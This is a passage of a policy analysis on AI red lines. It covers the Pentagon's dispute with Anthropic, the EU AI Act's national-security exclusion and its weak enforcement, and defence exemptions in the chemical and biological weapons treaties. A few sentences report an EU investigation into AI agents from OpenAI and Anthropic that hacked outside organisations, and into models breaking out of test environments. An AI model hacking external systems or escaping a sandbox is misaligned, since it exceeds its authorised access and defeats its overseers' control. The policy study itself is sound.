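Pessimists about red lines can argue that a major power has shown it will not accept outside limits on its military AI. The Pentagon rejected two narrow bans on things it said it did not want to do, and was ready to punish Anthropic, an American supplier, over them, even though Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon complied. In his memo, Michael listed as one risk that Anthropic's terms "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law" (DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon). A treaty with broader bans and inspections would restrict the same officials much more.

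Much of the government's case was about who had set the limits. Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the fate of the armed forces. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the appeals case, objected to a supplier's "private veto over lawful operations". It argued that people accountable to the public should set the terms of war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

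These objections mostly do not apply to a treaty that the president signs and the Senate approves. A red line agreed with China would also restrain China's military in return for restraining America's, which Anthropic's terms did not do.

The record supports this narrower interpretation. The same administration awarded Anthropic its contract in 2025 with both bans in force, and its officials insisted throughout that they would stay within the law, which a treaty could change. That doesn't show that they would agree to such a treaty. At the United Nations, Trump rejected international control of AI, which suggests that this administration, at least, would not.

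One of the appeals court's worries does apply to treaties that ban behaviours, because companies would have to build the refusal into the model itself. A military laboratory's system might then refuse to help with work on antidotes at a critical moment, much as Katsas feared. So a government willing to accept limits on how its forces use AI might still demand an exemption from rules about how companies build it.

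## How does the EU AI Act exclude national security, and has that weakened its bans?

The EU's AI Act does not apply when a government or its contractor uses an AI system exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So far nobody has publicly shown a government using this exclusion to escape one of the Act's bans. But authorities have barely begun to enforce the bans, and an intelligence service that relies on the exclusion doesn't have to tell anyone. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the exclusion does no harm.

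The Act became law in 2024 and is the closest thing yet to a binding set of AI red lines. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes it as the first law to draw them. Article 5 originally banned eight practices, including scoring people on their social behaviour, predicting crimes from someone's personality alone, building face databases from pictures scraped from the internet, and reading employees' emotions at work. The ban that matters most to security agencies covers live facial recognition by police in public places. It has exceptions for finding certain victims, stopping specific threats such as terrorist attacks, and tracing suspects in listed crimes. Companies that break a ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

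### What Article 2(3) excludes

Article 2(3) contains the exclusion. Its current wording appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The article leaves member states' powers over national security untouched and excludes AI systems from the Act in so far as they are sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also excludes systems that have not been sold or deployed in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for those purposes. The Act would therefore not apply if a European army received target analyses from a system that runs only in the United States.

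As in the Council of Europe's treaty, the exclusion depends on what the AI is used for, whoever uses it, so an intelligence service's contractor can also be outside the Act. A defence ministry that uses AI to sift applications for jobs in its canteen is probably covered, because hiring cooks serves no clear defence purpose.

The word "exclusively" limits the article's exclusion, and the AI Act's *Recital 24*, a paragraph of the preamble that guides interpretation, explains how far. If a company sells a system for both national security and policing, the company must comply with the Act. A security agency's use of that system for national security is still outside the Act, as is an army's use of a product sold only to civilians. A military system comes under the Act if someone uses it for civilian or police work, even temporarily, and that user must make sure it complies.

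As a result, the word restricts companies more than agencies. A company can't exempt its product from the Act just by selling it to the army. But an agency can buy any product on the market and use it for security work without the Act's restrictions, because each use is judged separately.

### One facial-recognition system, three uses

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) include several examples about facial recognition. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the examples show how the rules interact.

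Suppose a company sells the same live facial-recognition software to a city's police and to an intelligence service. The Act covers the software because the company also sells it for policing. Selling it does not violate Article 5, which prohibits only the use of such software, not its sale. The company mainly has to follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which will not apply to biometric software until 2 December 2027.

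Police would break the ban if they used live facial recognition on a shopping street to find a shoplifter, because shoplifting is not one of the crimes for which the Act permits it. They could use the same cameras to look for a kidnapped child if they had the authorisation the Act requires.

The intelligence service then runs the software on the same street to follow a suspected foreign agent. The Commission treats live recognition for gathering intelligence as a national-security use, so neither the ban nor the authorisation procedure applies. The exclusion still holds if the service hires a private firm to operate the cameras.

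Finally, the service lends its copy to the police for a weekend, and they go back to looking for the shoplifter. The Act covers the software again, so the police must check that it complies before they use it, and the ban applies to them as it did before.

The rules work less well if the intelligence service keeps the software, finds the shoplifter itself and passes the name to the police. Its purpose would then be law enforcement, which the Act covers, but an outsider could not tell this without knowing why the service ran the search. If the suspect is a terrorist, even an honest official might struggle to say which purpose applies, because preventing terrorism is both a national-security task and police work.

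The rule about lending has a similar weakness. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) ask what guarantees that a military system will comply once police or prisons start using it. The duty to comply falls on the new user, and an inspector who does not know about the loan cannot check whether that duty is met.

The national governments kept this freedom for themselves. The EU's own police and border agencies, Europol and Frontex, are inside the Act.

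### How governments won the exclusion

The best account of the negotiations is *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025). The three journalists, working for Investigate Europe, analysed more than 100 internal documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors.

On 18 November 2022, according to the minutes, France's representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The journalists report that the clause under discussion would have let only the military conduct surveillance in public places. France wanted every authority to be allowed to do so when national security required it. At a later meeting, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France's position. The nine countries together have roughly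 two-fifths of the EU's population, enough to block a law under the Council's voting rules.

The European Parliament resisted this but failed. A Parliament source involved in the talks called the fight "one of the toughest". The last round began on 6 December 2023 and lasted a day and a half. One official recalled that the negotiators got to the bans at six in the morning, after a night without sleep.

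The minutes also show governments weakening the bans, which probably matters more for everyday policing than Article 2(3) does. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, so police and border guards may use it. The ban on sorting people by religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data has an exception that police can use. Spain's ambassador defended crime-prediction software as an important policing tool, and the final text allows some of it if a human makes the assessment. Greece asked for an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones. The narrow definitions and permitted purposes are written into the bans, so they would have remained even if Parliament had defeated the national-security exclusion.

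As the Commission interprets it, the national-security exclusion permits less than Maggiore and colleagues feared. They warned that police with national-security concerns could now freely use AI to watch climate demonstrations and political protests. Two weeks later, the Commission published guidelines stating that the Act covers AI whenever police use it to prevent crime or protect public security. To use the exclusion, a government would have to show that watching a protest was a matter of national security, which is a much stricter standard in EU law than public security.

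### The conflict with the Court of Justice

The demands come from a line of Court of Justice cases about telephone and internet data. Governments had required communications companies to keep their customers' data, or hand it over, on national security grounds. The Court limited this in *La Quadrature du Net* and *Privacy International* in 2020 and in *SpaceNet* in 2022.

The Court defined national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests. This includes preventing acts, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's political, constitutional, social or economic order. Road safety and the running of the courts do not qualify. In *SpaceNet*, the Court added that a government can order companies to retain everyone's data for a limited time only if the threat to national security is genuine and either present or foreseeable.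 The Court has long held that governments must interpret any security exception to EU law strictly. In *Privacy International*, it ruled that a national measure is not exempt from EU law just because its purpose is national security.

Article 2(3) conflicts with these rulings most clearly in how it treats private companies. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that *La Quadrature du Net* confined the exception to purely governmental activity. If a government makes private firms do part of the work, EU law applies and the Court can review it. The AI Act instead excludes security work "regardless of the type of entity" that performs it. Vogiatzoglou notes that member states had responded to the Court in 2021 by proposing almost the same clause for a law on electronic privacy. In her view, the exclusion arguably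 contradicts the Court's case law, which ranks above the AI Act.

Constantino and van der Linden use the same ruling to argue, more modestly, that the EU treaties did not oblige lawmakers to exempt national security. If they are right, European governments excluded it by choice and used the treaties as a respectable reason. The argument from legal competence, which also featured in the Council of Europe talks, would then explain less of the exclusion than it seems to.

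The Court might not find the clause unlawful. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, treat it as an open question whether rulings about communications data extend to AI. The Commission's guidelines don't resolve the conflict either. They state that private operators can benefit from the exclusion, but also quote the Court's statement that national security does not make EU law inapplicable.

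The Court's definition of national security will probably be easier to apply to the AI Act than its treatment of private firms. The Act doesn't define national security, so a judge can use the Court's strict definition without contradicting the text. But the preamble expressly includes private entities in the exclusion, so a judge would have to override the text to apply the Act to contractors.

A strict definition would still be hard to apply. Vogiatzoglou points out that EU law describes threats to public security, which the Act covers, in terms very similar to those it uses for threats to national security. The Court separates the two by how serious and specific the threat is. A company can't know that when it puts a product on the market, because the threat may not exist yet. Intelligence services also increasingly work alongside police, so the organisations overlap too.

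A court can reject a government's claim that the exclusion applies, so legally the exclusion is not self-judging. But the government makes the first decision, often in secret, and people can't sue until they find out about it.

### Feared use and proven use

Hungary is campaigners' most prominent example of a possible breach. In March 2025 its parliament allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches, and people who attend a banned march risk a fine of up to €500. According to eucrim's *Hungary*, a chronicle of rule-of-law developments, the new law also let the authorities use facial recognition on anyone suspected of a petty offence, including marchers. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch pointed out that the AI Act does not permit live facial recognition for petty offences.

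Hungary had not invoked the national-security exclusion when Prabu and Wisniak wrote about it in February 2026, but they fear that it easily could have. Such a claim would be hard to justify under the Court's definition, since a parade whose participants risk a fine poses little threat to the state's stability. The government could more simply argue that the ban did not apply, because the Act bans only live recognition, including recognition after a short delay meant to get around the rule. A Commission spokesperson said that the legality of Hungary's plan would depend on whether the police identified people live or afterwards, as reported in Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Police who filmed the march and searched for the faces a week later might not need an exemption.

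Hungary does show how slowly the AI Act's ban is enforced. The Commission said in March 2025 that it would not hesitate to act, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* records that campaigners were asking it to start legal proceedings that autumn, before another banned march in Pécs. They were still asking the following February. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán then lost the April 2026 election, so the courts may never rule on the facial recognition. His successor, Péter Magyar, had not committed to withdrawing the Pride ban when the Court of Justice ruled against an earlier Hungarian law on LGBTI content, according to ILGA-Europe's *Infringement ruling tests whether Magyar will Put pro-EU commitments into practice*.

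Prabu and Wisniak also describe two governments that did make security claims, both about welfare software. Spain introduced a system called BOSCO in 2017 to decide who gets help with their electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish civil-society group, asked for the source code in 2018, and the government refused, partly on national-security grounds. In 2025 Spain's Supreme Court rejected that argument and ordered the government to provide access.

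Serbia passed a law in 2021 that brought algorithms into decisions about social benefits. Critics feared it would discriminate against Roma people, among others. When the country's equality commissioner asked to see the algorithm, the government refused on national-security grounds.

Neither government was using the AI Act's exclusion, since both systems predate the Act and Serbia is not in the EU. Both governments were trying to keep an algorithm secret, not claiming the right to run a banned one. The cases are still good evidence that officials will stretch "national security" to cover things that have very little to do with it. A government that claims electricity vouchers are a security matter will probably be at least as willing to make that claim about facial recognition. Spain's courts corrected the abuse, but only seven years after Civio's request.

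France may be a better guide to the programmes that the exclusion protects. Since 2015, French law has allowed intelligence services to run algorithms over large sets of communications metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) to look for possible terrorists. A 2024 law added an experimental algorithm to detect foreign interference. These programmes look like genuine national-security work, so the exclusion probably covers them. But their details are secret, and it isn't clear that any of the bans would apply to them even without the exclusion. French officials described the country's best-known experiment, the AI cameras that watched crowds at the 2024 Paris Olympics, as a public-security measure and did not rely on national security to justify it.

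Few cases were likely to become public. A security service that uses live facial recognition for national security does not have to seek approval, enter the system in a public register or announce that it is relying on Article 2(3), so there is no claim for journalists or judges to examine.

There is also very little enforcement for the national-security exclusion to block. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the rules on enforcing them. When the Commission published the report in May, governments were still choosing their enforcement authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the start of enforcement a year earlier, but had found no regulatory action over a banned practice by early 2026. The Portuguese government's summary of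 the Commission's report, digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), mentions that no breaches were reported. Given the Hungarian dispute, this is stronger evidence of under-reporting than of compliance.

The Act faced what journalists called its first enforcement test in October 2026. The EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The case did not concern police or intelligence agencies.

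### Laws that still apply to an exempt agency

Agencies exempt from the AI Act are still bound by other laws. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that he expects the exemptions to have little practical effect. He argued that national constitutions protect fundamental rights, so a practice can be illegal even if the Act doesn't ban it.

Data-protection law may restrict agencies more than the constitutions do, because so much security AI depends on personal data. The EU's data-protection rules also exclude national security, but Vogiatzoglou argues that the Court's case law keeps this exclusion narrow. If an intelligence service trains a system on data that an internet provider or the police first collected, data-protection law applies. She says the only AI systems entirely outside that law are those that process no personal data or only data about people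 outside the EU.

Some countries regulate their intelligence services directly. Constantino and van der Linden describe a 2017 Dutch law that requires the intelligence services to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms. They think these duties may be about as strict as the AI Act's. But the Netherlands is a favourable example, and they worry about member states whose services have a record of questionable conduct.

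The strongest reply to Ekker is that a ban is supposed to prevent violations. Yet Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, told Maggiore and colleagues that oversight mostly starts after a violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain.

These other laws also replace an outright ban with a case-by-case test. Article 5 forbids using live facial recognition to find a shoplifter, but where an exempt agency is involved, the government can argue successfully that the intrusion was necessary and proportionate.

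The market may also limit the exclusion. A company that wanted to sell a non-compliant system to intelligence agencies and a compliant one to police would have to build two versions, and Vogiatzoglou doubts this would be profitable. She suspects the exclusion may turn out to be more of a power play than something agencies use. Her argument is strongest for expensive products with few buyers and weaker for facial recognition, because an intelligence service can buy the compliant version and use it for something the police may not do.

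### What changed in 2026

EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but did not change the wording of the national-security exclusion in Article 2(3). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, changed two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one.

The same law added two bans to Article 5, one on AI that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent and one on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

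Lawmakers wrote a much narrower exemption into the ban on child abuse material. The ban does not apply where national law recognises a defence for people who handle such material legitimately. Police may generate it to investigate crimes, for example, and testers may try to make a system produce it to check its safeguards. Anyone who relies on this permitted-purpose clause has to show that their particular activity qualifies.

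The Article 2(3) exclusion also applies to the new bans. If an intelligence service faked intimate pictures of a foreign official to blackmail him, the AI Act would not prohibit it, although other laws might. It is hard to imagine a minister defending that exemption in public, but nobody had to, because the exclusion covers every ban, including any that lawmakers add later.

### What the Act can teach about weapons

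The Act's bans protect people's rights and regulate a market, so they are an imperfect guide to bans on weapons. Employers, schools, websites, welfare offices and police might engage in most of the practices listed in Article 5, so excluding military and national-security uses leaves most of that conduct banned. Armed forces are the main users of autonomous weapons, so a treaty banning those weapons would ban very little if it copied the exclusion in Article 2(3).

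The Commission's report says one member state proposed considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or spread malware capable of harming critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other EU laws covered the risk well enough but promised to keep monitoring it. A ban would have brought the Act closer to covering weapons, but Article 2(3) would still have exempted member states' military hackers.

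The rule for systems that change hands would also work badly for models that can design nerve agents. It works tolerably for cameras because police who borrow a system are a known body with legal duties, whereas someone who steals such a model would ignore the AI Act.

The limits on "national security" in EU law exist because the Court of Justice can overrule a government, as Spain's Supreme Court did over BOSCO. A global treaty on AI may also lack such a court. Even with one, a judgment could come too late to stop an engineered pathogen. The BOSCO ruling took seven years, which was already too long for people who needed help with their electricity bills.

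Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research and testing done before a system reaches the market, in civilian as well as military laboratories. For red lines on AI that escapes human control, this exclusion may matter more than the one for defence. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has already raised the question of whether the Act covers models that break out of a test environment.

The negotiations are better evidence of what governments want. Member states treated a national-security exclusion as essential even though they belong to the same union and are not in an arms race with one another, which suggests that they would insist on one at least as firmly where rivals are involved. But the AI Act also offered them nothing in exchange for restraint. France is no safer if Hungary stops scanning faces at a parade, whereas it would be much safer if Russia gave up an AI weapon.

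The justification in Recital 24 also helps supporters of a treaty. It treats military uses separately from national security and calls public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. Constantino and van der Linden are not reassured by this, because courts enforce the laws of war years late, if at all. But the recital's reasoning supports negotiating international rules, and EU governments that relied on it to exclude military AI from the Act will find it awkward to argue that military AI should be exempt from international rules too.

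## What do the chemical and biological weapons bans permit for defence?

Both treaties let states handle banned poisons and germs to protect people against them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines this permission with weight limits, declarations and inspections. The older Biological Weapons Convention has no weight limits and no inspectors. The worst failures of both bans were outright violations by governments that would probably have ignored a stricter exemption too. This is mildly encouraging for those who want AI red lines to leave room for defence laboratories. But the chemical exemption depends heavily on weight limits, which can't be applied to computer files.

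### Protective work under a one-tonne limit

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans far more than a list of chemicals. Article II, as published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the treaty's inspections), treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone intends it for "purposes not prohibited". There are four kinds of permitted purpose:

- peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
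- protective purposes, which must be "directly related" to protection against toxic chemicals or chemical weapons;
- military purposes that don't use a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

Chlorine is therefore legal for treating water but counts as a chemical weapon when dropped in barrels from a helicopter. The definition also covers molecules not yet invented. If an AI model designs a new nerve agent and an army makes it to kill people, the army has broken the treaty even though the agent is not on any list.

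Governments can easily lie about purpose, so the treaty also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to fit the stated purpose. For example, a government with 200 tonnes of sarin can't plausibly claim to be testing gas masks. India's national authority for the convention (NACWC) explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that this objective requirement protects against abuse of the test of intent.

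The treaty sets numerical limits on the most dangerous chemicals, which it lists in Schedule 1 and which include nerve and blister agents. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It may use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Most production has to take place at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.

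Suppose a military laboratory wants to make 50 grams of nerve agent to test an antidote. If the laboratory is new, its government must send the OPCW a technical description at least 180 days before work begins. Every year the government declares what the laboratory made, how much, and what it used the agent for, along with its plans for the next year. Inspectors then check that the laboratory makes only the declared chemicals, in amounts that fit the declared need, and that nobody has diverted any.

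A university laboratory making the same 50 grams for medical research would face none of these requirements. The annex waives declarations and inspections for laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, but expressly excludes protective work. The drafters subjected defence laboratories to more scrutiny than civilian ones, whereas the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention exempt defence work.

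States must also report each year on their wider protective programmes. Britain, for example, sent the OPCW information about its 2023 chemical defence programme in March 2024, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

Many states use this permission. By March 2026, 24 had declared plans for Schedule 1 facilities that year, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The list covers medical and research work as well as protection, and includes the United States, China, India, Pakistan and Iran. Russia is not on it, but this proves little by itself, because a state that makes none of these chemicals has nothing to declare.

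Inspectors put more work into each inspection of a Schedule 1 facility than into one of an ordinary chemical plant. In 2024, the OPCW carried out 11 inspections of Schedule 1 facilities, which took an average of 21 inspector-days each, compared with eight for plants that make no listed chemicals (OPCW, 2025).

The ban remained effective despite this exemption. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all of it under OPCW verification except 2.913 tonnes withdrawn for permitted purposes. That is about 0.004% of the most dangerous category. States can also make new agent within the limits, but even a full tonne is tiny compared with the more than 1,300 tonnes that Syria declared.

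The limit offers less protection against assassination than against chemical warfare, because an assassin needs only a few grams of nerve agent, while an army needs tonnes. A lawful protective laboratory could hold enough for many assassinations.

### The exemption for police

The law-enforcement clause is looser than the protective one because it sets no quantity limit and names no chemicals. Police can't use nerve agents, because law enforcement is not a permitted use of Schedule 1 chemicals, but many powerful drugs fall outside that schedule.

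In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian security forces pumped an aerosol containing fentanyl-like drugs into the building to knock everyone out before storming it. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs and the poor medical care that followed. Russia could argue that it was enforcing the law against terrorists on its own territory, which the Chemical Weapons Convention appears to permit. Critics said that the dose could not be controlled, and that research on such drugs for the police would give armies a new weapon.

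The treaty's members took 19 years to respond. In December 2021 they decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that spraying drugs which act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Russia and China voted against. The decision interprets the treaty without amending it, so its opponents can dispute how far it binds them. It also covers only aerosols, not other ways of delivering the same drugs. Still, a large majority narrowed a permitted-purpose clause after the gap had become clear, without renegotiating the treaty.

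Tear gas poses a similar problem. Police may use it on rioters, but the treaty forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. In 2024, Ukraine asked the OPCW for help with a suspected chemical incident in its Dnipropetrovsk region. The samples Ukraine supplied contained CS, a common tear gas, but the laboratory results could not establish who had used it. Finding a store of CS does not show a violation either, because any state may lawfully buy it for its police.

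The theatre siege and the battlefield use of tear gas are the clearest failures of an exemption in the chemical treaty. Both involved the police clause, which has no numerical limits. No comparable abuse of the protective clause is publicly known, although a state that abused it carefully might leave little evidence.

### A purpose test that nobody checks

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention includes an exemption for peaceful purposes, including protection, in its definition of what is banned. In the copy published by NTI, a non-profit group that works on weapons of mass destruction, each state undertakes "never in any circumstance" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic work prevents disease, as vaccines do.) The Global Call's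 red lines could also permit some purposes through their definitions, even though they apply "under any circumstances".

The article's second paragraph bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It does not mention protective purposes.

The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Like the chemical treaty, it restricts types and quantities, but it sets no numerical limits. A weight limit would have achieved less for biological agents than for chemicals, because a laboratory that keeps one tube of anthrax for vaccine research can grow as much as its equipment allows.

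The treaty also has no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Members agreed in the 1980s to exchange information about their laboratories each year, but many don't do so. They then spent years negotiating a protocol on declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose biodefence and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

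The Soviet Union had already shown that the purpose test could do little on its own. It signed the convention in 1972, became one of the three governments that keep the treaty's official documents, and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation for making medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat did some genuine medical work, but its institutes also developed plague, anthrax and other diseases as weapons. By most accounts, it employed tens of thousands of people.

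In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments understood the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The Soviet government plainly violated the ban, because no reading of "protective" covers filling warheads with plague. But the permitted purposes made the violation easy to hide, since a fermenter for vaccines looks much like a fermenter for anthrax and no outsider had a right to inspect the facilities. A narrower exemption would have changed little, because the Soviet government would have violated that too.

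Inspections might have helped, though perhaps less than their supporters hope. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in the early 1990s, and their hosts gave civilian explanations for much of the suspicious equipment. Russia never let the experts into its military biological sites.

### Three American projects

On 4 September 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed in the *New York Times* that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects close to the limits of the Biological Weapons Convention.

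Under Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs, because it feared that such devices were for sale. The copies had no fuse and contained no live pathogen. Under Bacchus, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment available on the open market, to find out whether terrorists could do the same undetected. The factory made only harmless bacteria. Under Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

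The government argued that all three projects were legal because they were protective. It said that a country can't defend itself against a weapon it doesn't understand, and that the amounts involved were far too small for an attack. This is persuasive for Jefferson, since testing a vaccine against a known threat is close to what "prophylactic" means. It is fairly persuasive for Bacchus, which involved no dangerous germs.

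Clear Vision is harder to defend. Critics, some of them inside the US government, pointed to Article I's second paragraph, which bans delivery devices with no exception for protective ones. Its defenders replied that a replica built for measurement is not "designed" for hostile purposes, whatever the original was for. The critics' reading seems better. If a good motive made a germ bomb legal, any state could build one to study it, and the second paragraph would add almost nothing to the first.

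Secrecy did at least as much damage as the legal doubts. The United States had left the projects out of its annual declarations. Its own lawyers had decided that the projects were lawful, an explanation it would hardly have accepted from Iran. No outside body could review the lawyers' judgement, so in practice each state decided for itself whether its work fell under the protective clause.

Weeks after the article appeared, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He died in 2008, before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

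If the FBI was right, an insider took material produced by a lawful programme with a genuine protective purpose, and this is the most serious known failure to arise under either treaty's protective exemption.

### Nerve agents after the stockpiles

The chemical treaty's worst failures involved undeclared chemicals and chemical attacks, not the protective clause. Syria joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds. It handed over its declared chemicals for destruction but kept others. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, states that inspectors could never verify Syria's declaration and that they documented numerous chemical attacks after it joined. They identified the Syrian armed forces as responsible for some of these attacks.

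Since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors have been able to search more freely. The OPCW (2025) said in July 2025 that it had "no doubt" the former authorities had continuously tried to mislead it. The OPCW (2026) later reported that more than 100 locations may have had some part in the chemical weapons programme, and that its staff had visited 20 of them. The new authorities also handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents. Investigators are still assigning blame for old attacks. Their fifth report, in January 2026, held the Assad regime responsible for a 2016 attack in Kafr Zita, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

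Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its chemical weapons, and the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all those it had declared. Less than six months later, someone used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet chemists, against the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. They survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died after handling a perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny also survived a poisoning with an agent of this type. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

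Neither attack had anything to do with protection, and Russia has never claimed otherwise. The one-tonne limit didn't matter either, because the Salisbury attackers used a tiny fraction of a tonne.

Members responded in 2019 by adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, the first such change since the treaty began, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The OPCW tested Navalny's samples and found that the agent used on him was not on the expanded list. Using it was still illegal, because the treaty's basic definition of a chemical weapon depends on purpose. This is a good argument for defining AI red lines by purpose too, and for treating any list of forbidden outputs as an aid to enforcement.

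Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection in another member it suspects of cheating, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. No state has ever asked for one, even after the Salisbury poisonings. Governments presumably fear that inspectors would arrive too late and that finding nothing would appear to clear the accused state. They may also fear retaliation. If an AI treaty gave its members the same right, they might never use it either.

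### How defence laboratories use AI

States use AI in CBRN defence to detect attacks, assess threats and design countermeasures. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, for instance, spent 2025 developing AI tools to find distinctive chemical signatures in laboratory data, so that investigators can compare samples of chemical agents and perhaps trace their origin. The work was part of an OPCW research challenge.

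The fullest public account of such uses is the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report that a working group of its scientific advisers completed in March. The group's 15 members came from 14 countries. The European Union and the United States helped pay for the work, and China hosted one of the meetings, so the United States and China still cooperate on this branch of AI security despite their rivalry.

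Detection is the easiest use of AI to justify, because detection tools give an attacker relatively little help. Most detectors compare a sample's chemical fingerprint with a library of known substances, and they are less reliable when the substance is not in the library. AI can predict the fingerprints of chemicals that no laboratory has measured, and can combine readings from different sensors to reduce false alarms.

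Threat assessment is more sensitive. Very little public information exists about the nerve agents that members added to Schedule 1 after the Salisbury poisonings. The OPCW working group suggests using AI to estimate the agents' properties, so that inspectors know whether their protective suits and detectors work against them. Drug companies already use AI to search for promising molecules, and the same methods could find better treatments for poisoning. Other work on countermeasures includes the search in Texas for a nerve-agent "vaccine" and OpenAI's offer of its restricted life-sciences model to government biodefence teams.

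In its fourteenth and most far-reaching recommendation, the group asks the OPCW to explore AI tools that would map the chemicals related to known warfare agents, including possible new ways to make those agents from ingredients that no treaty controls. The aim is to find gaps in the inspection system before an attacker does. That aim is sensible, but the OPCW, which polices the ban, would then own a catalogue of ways around the treaty.

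The same report warns that AI lets people with less expertise identify dangerous chemicals. It proposes that companies selling chemical-design software verify their users, screen requests and test models for dangerous abilities before release. It also calls on the OPCW to develop a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries or anonymous access for sensitive work. These signs would help to catch an amateur, but an inspector would learn much less from a defence laboratory's logs, because its staff routinely make sensitive queries for official reasons.

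### The 2022 drug-discovery experiment

AI research done for protection has already produced the kind of thing it was meant to warn about. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, holds conferences on how new science might affect the weapons bans. For one conference, it asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to find drugs for rare diseases, to discuss how its technology could be misused.

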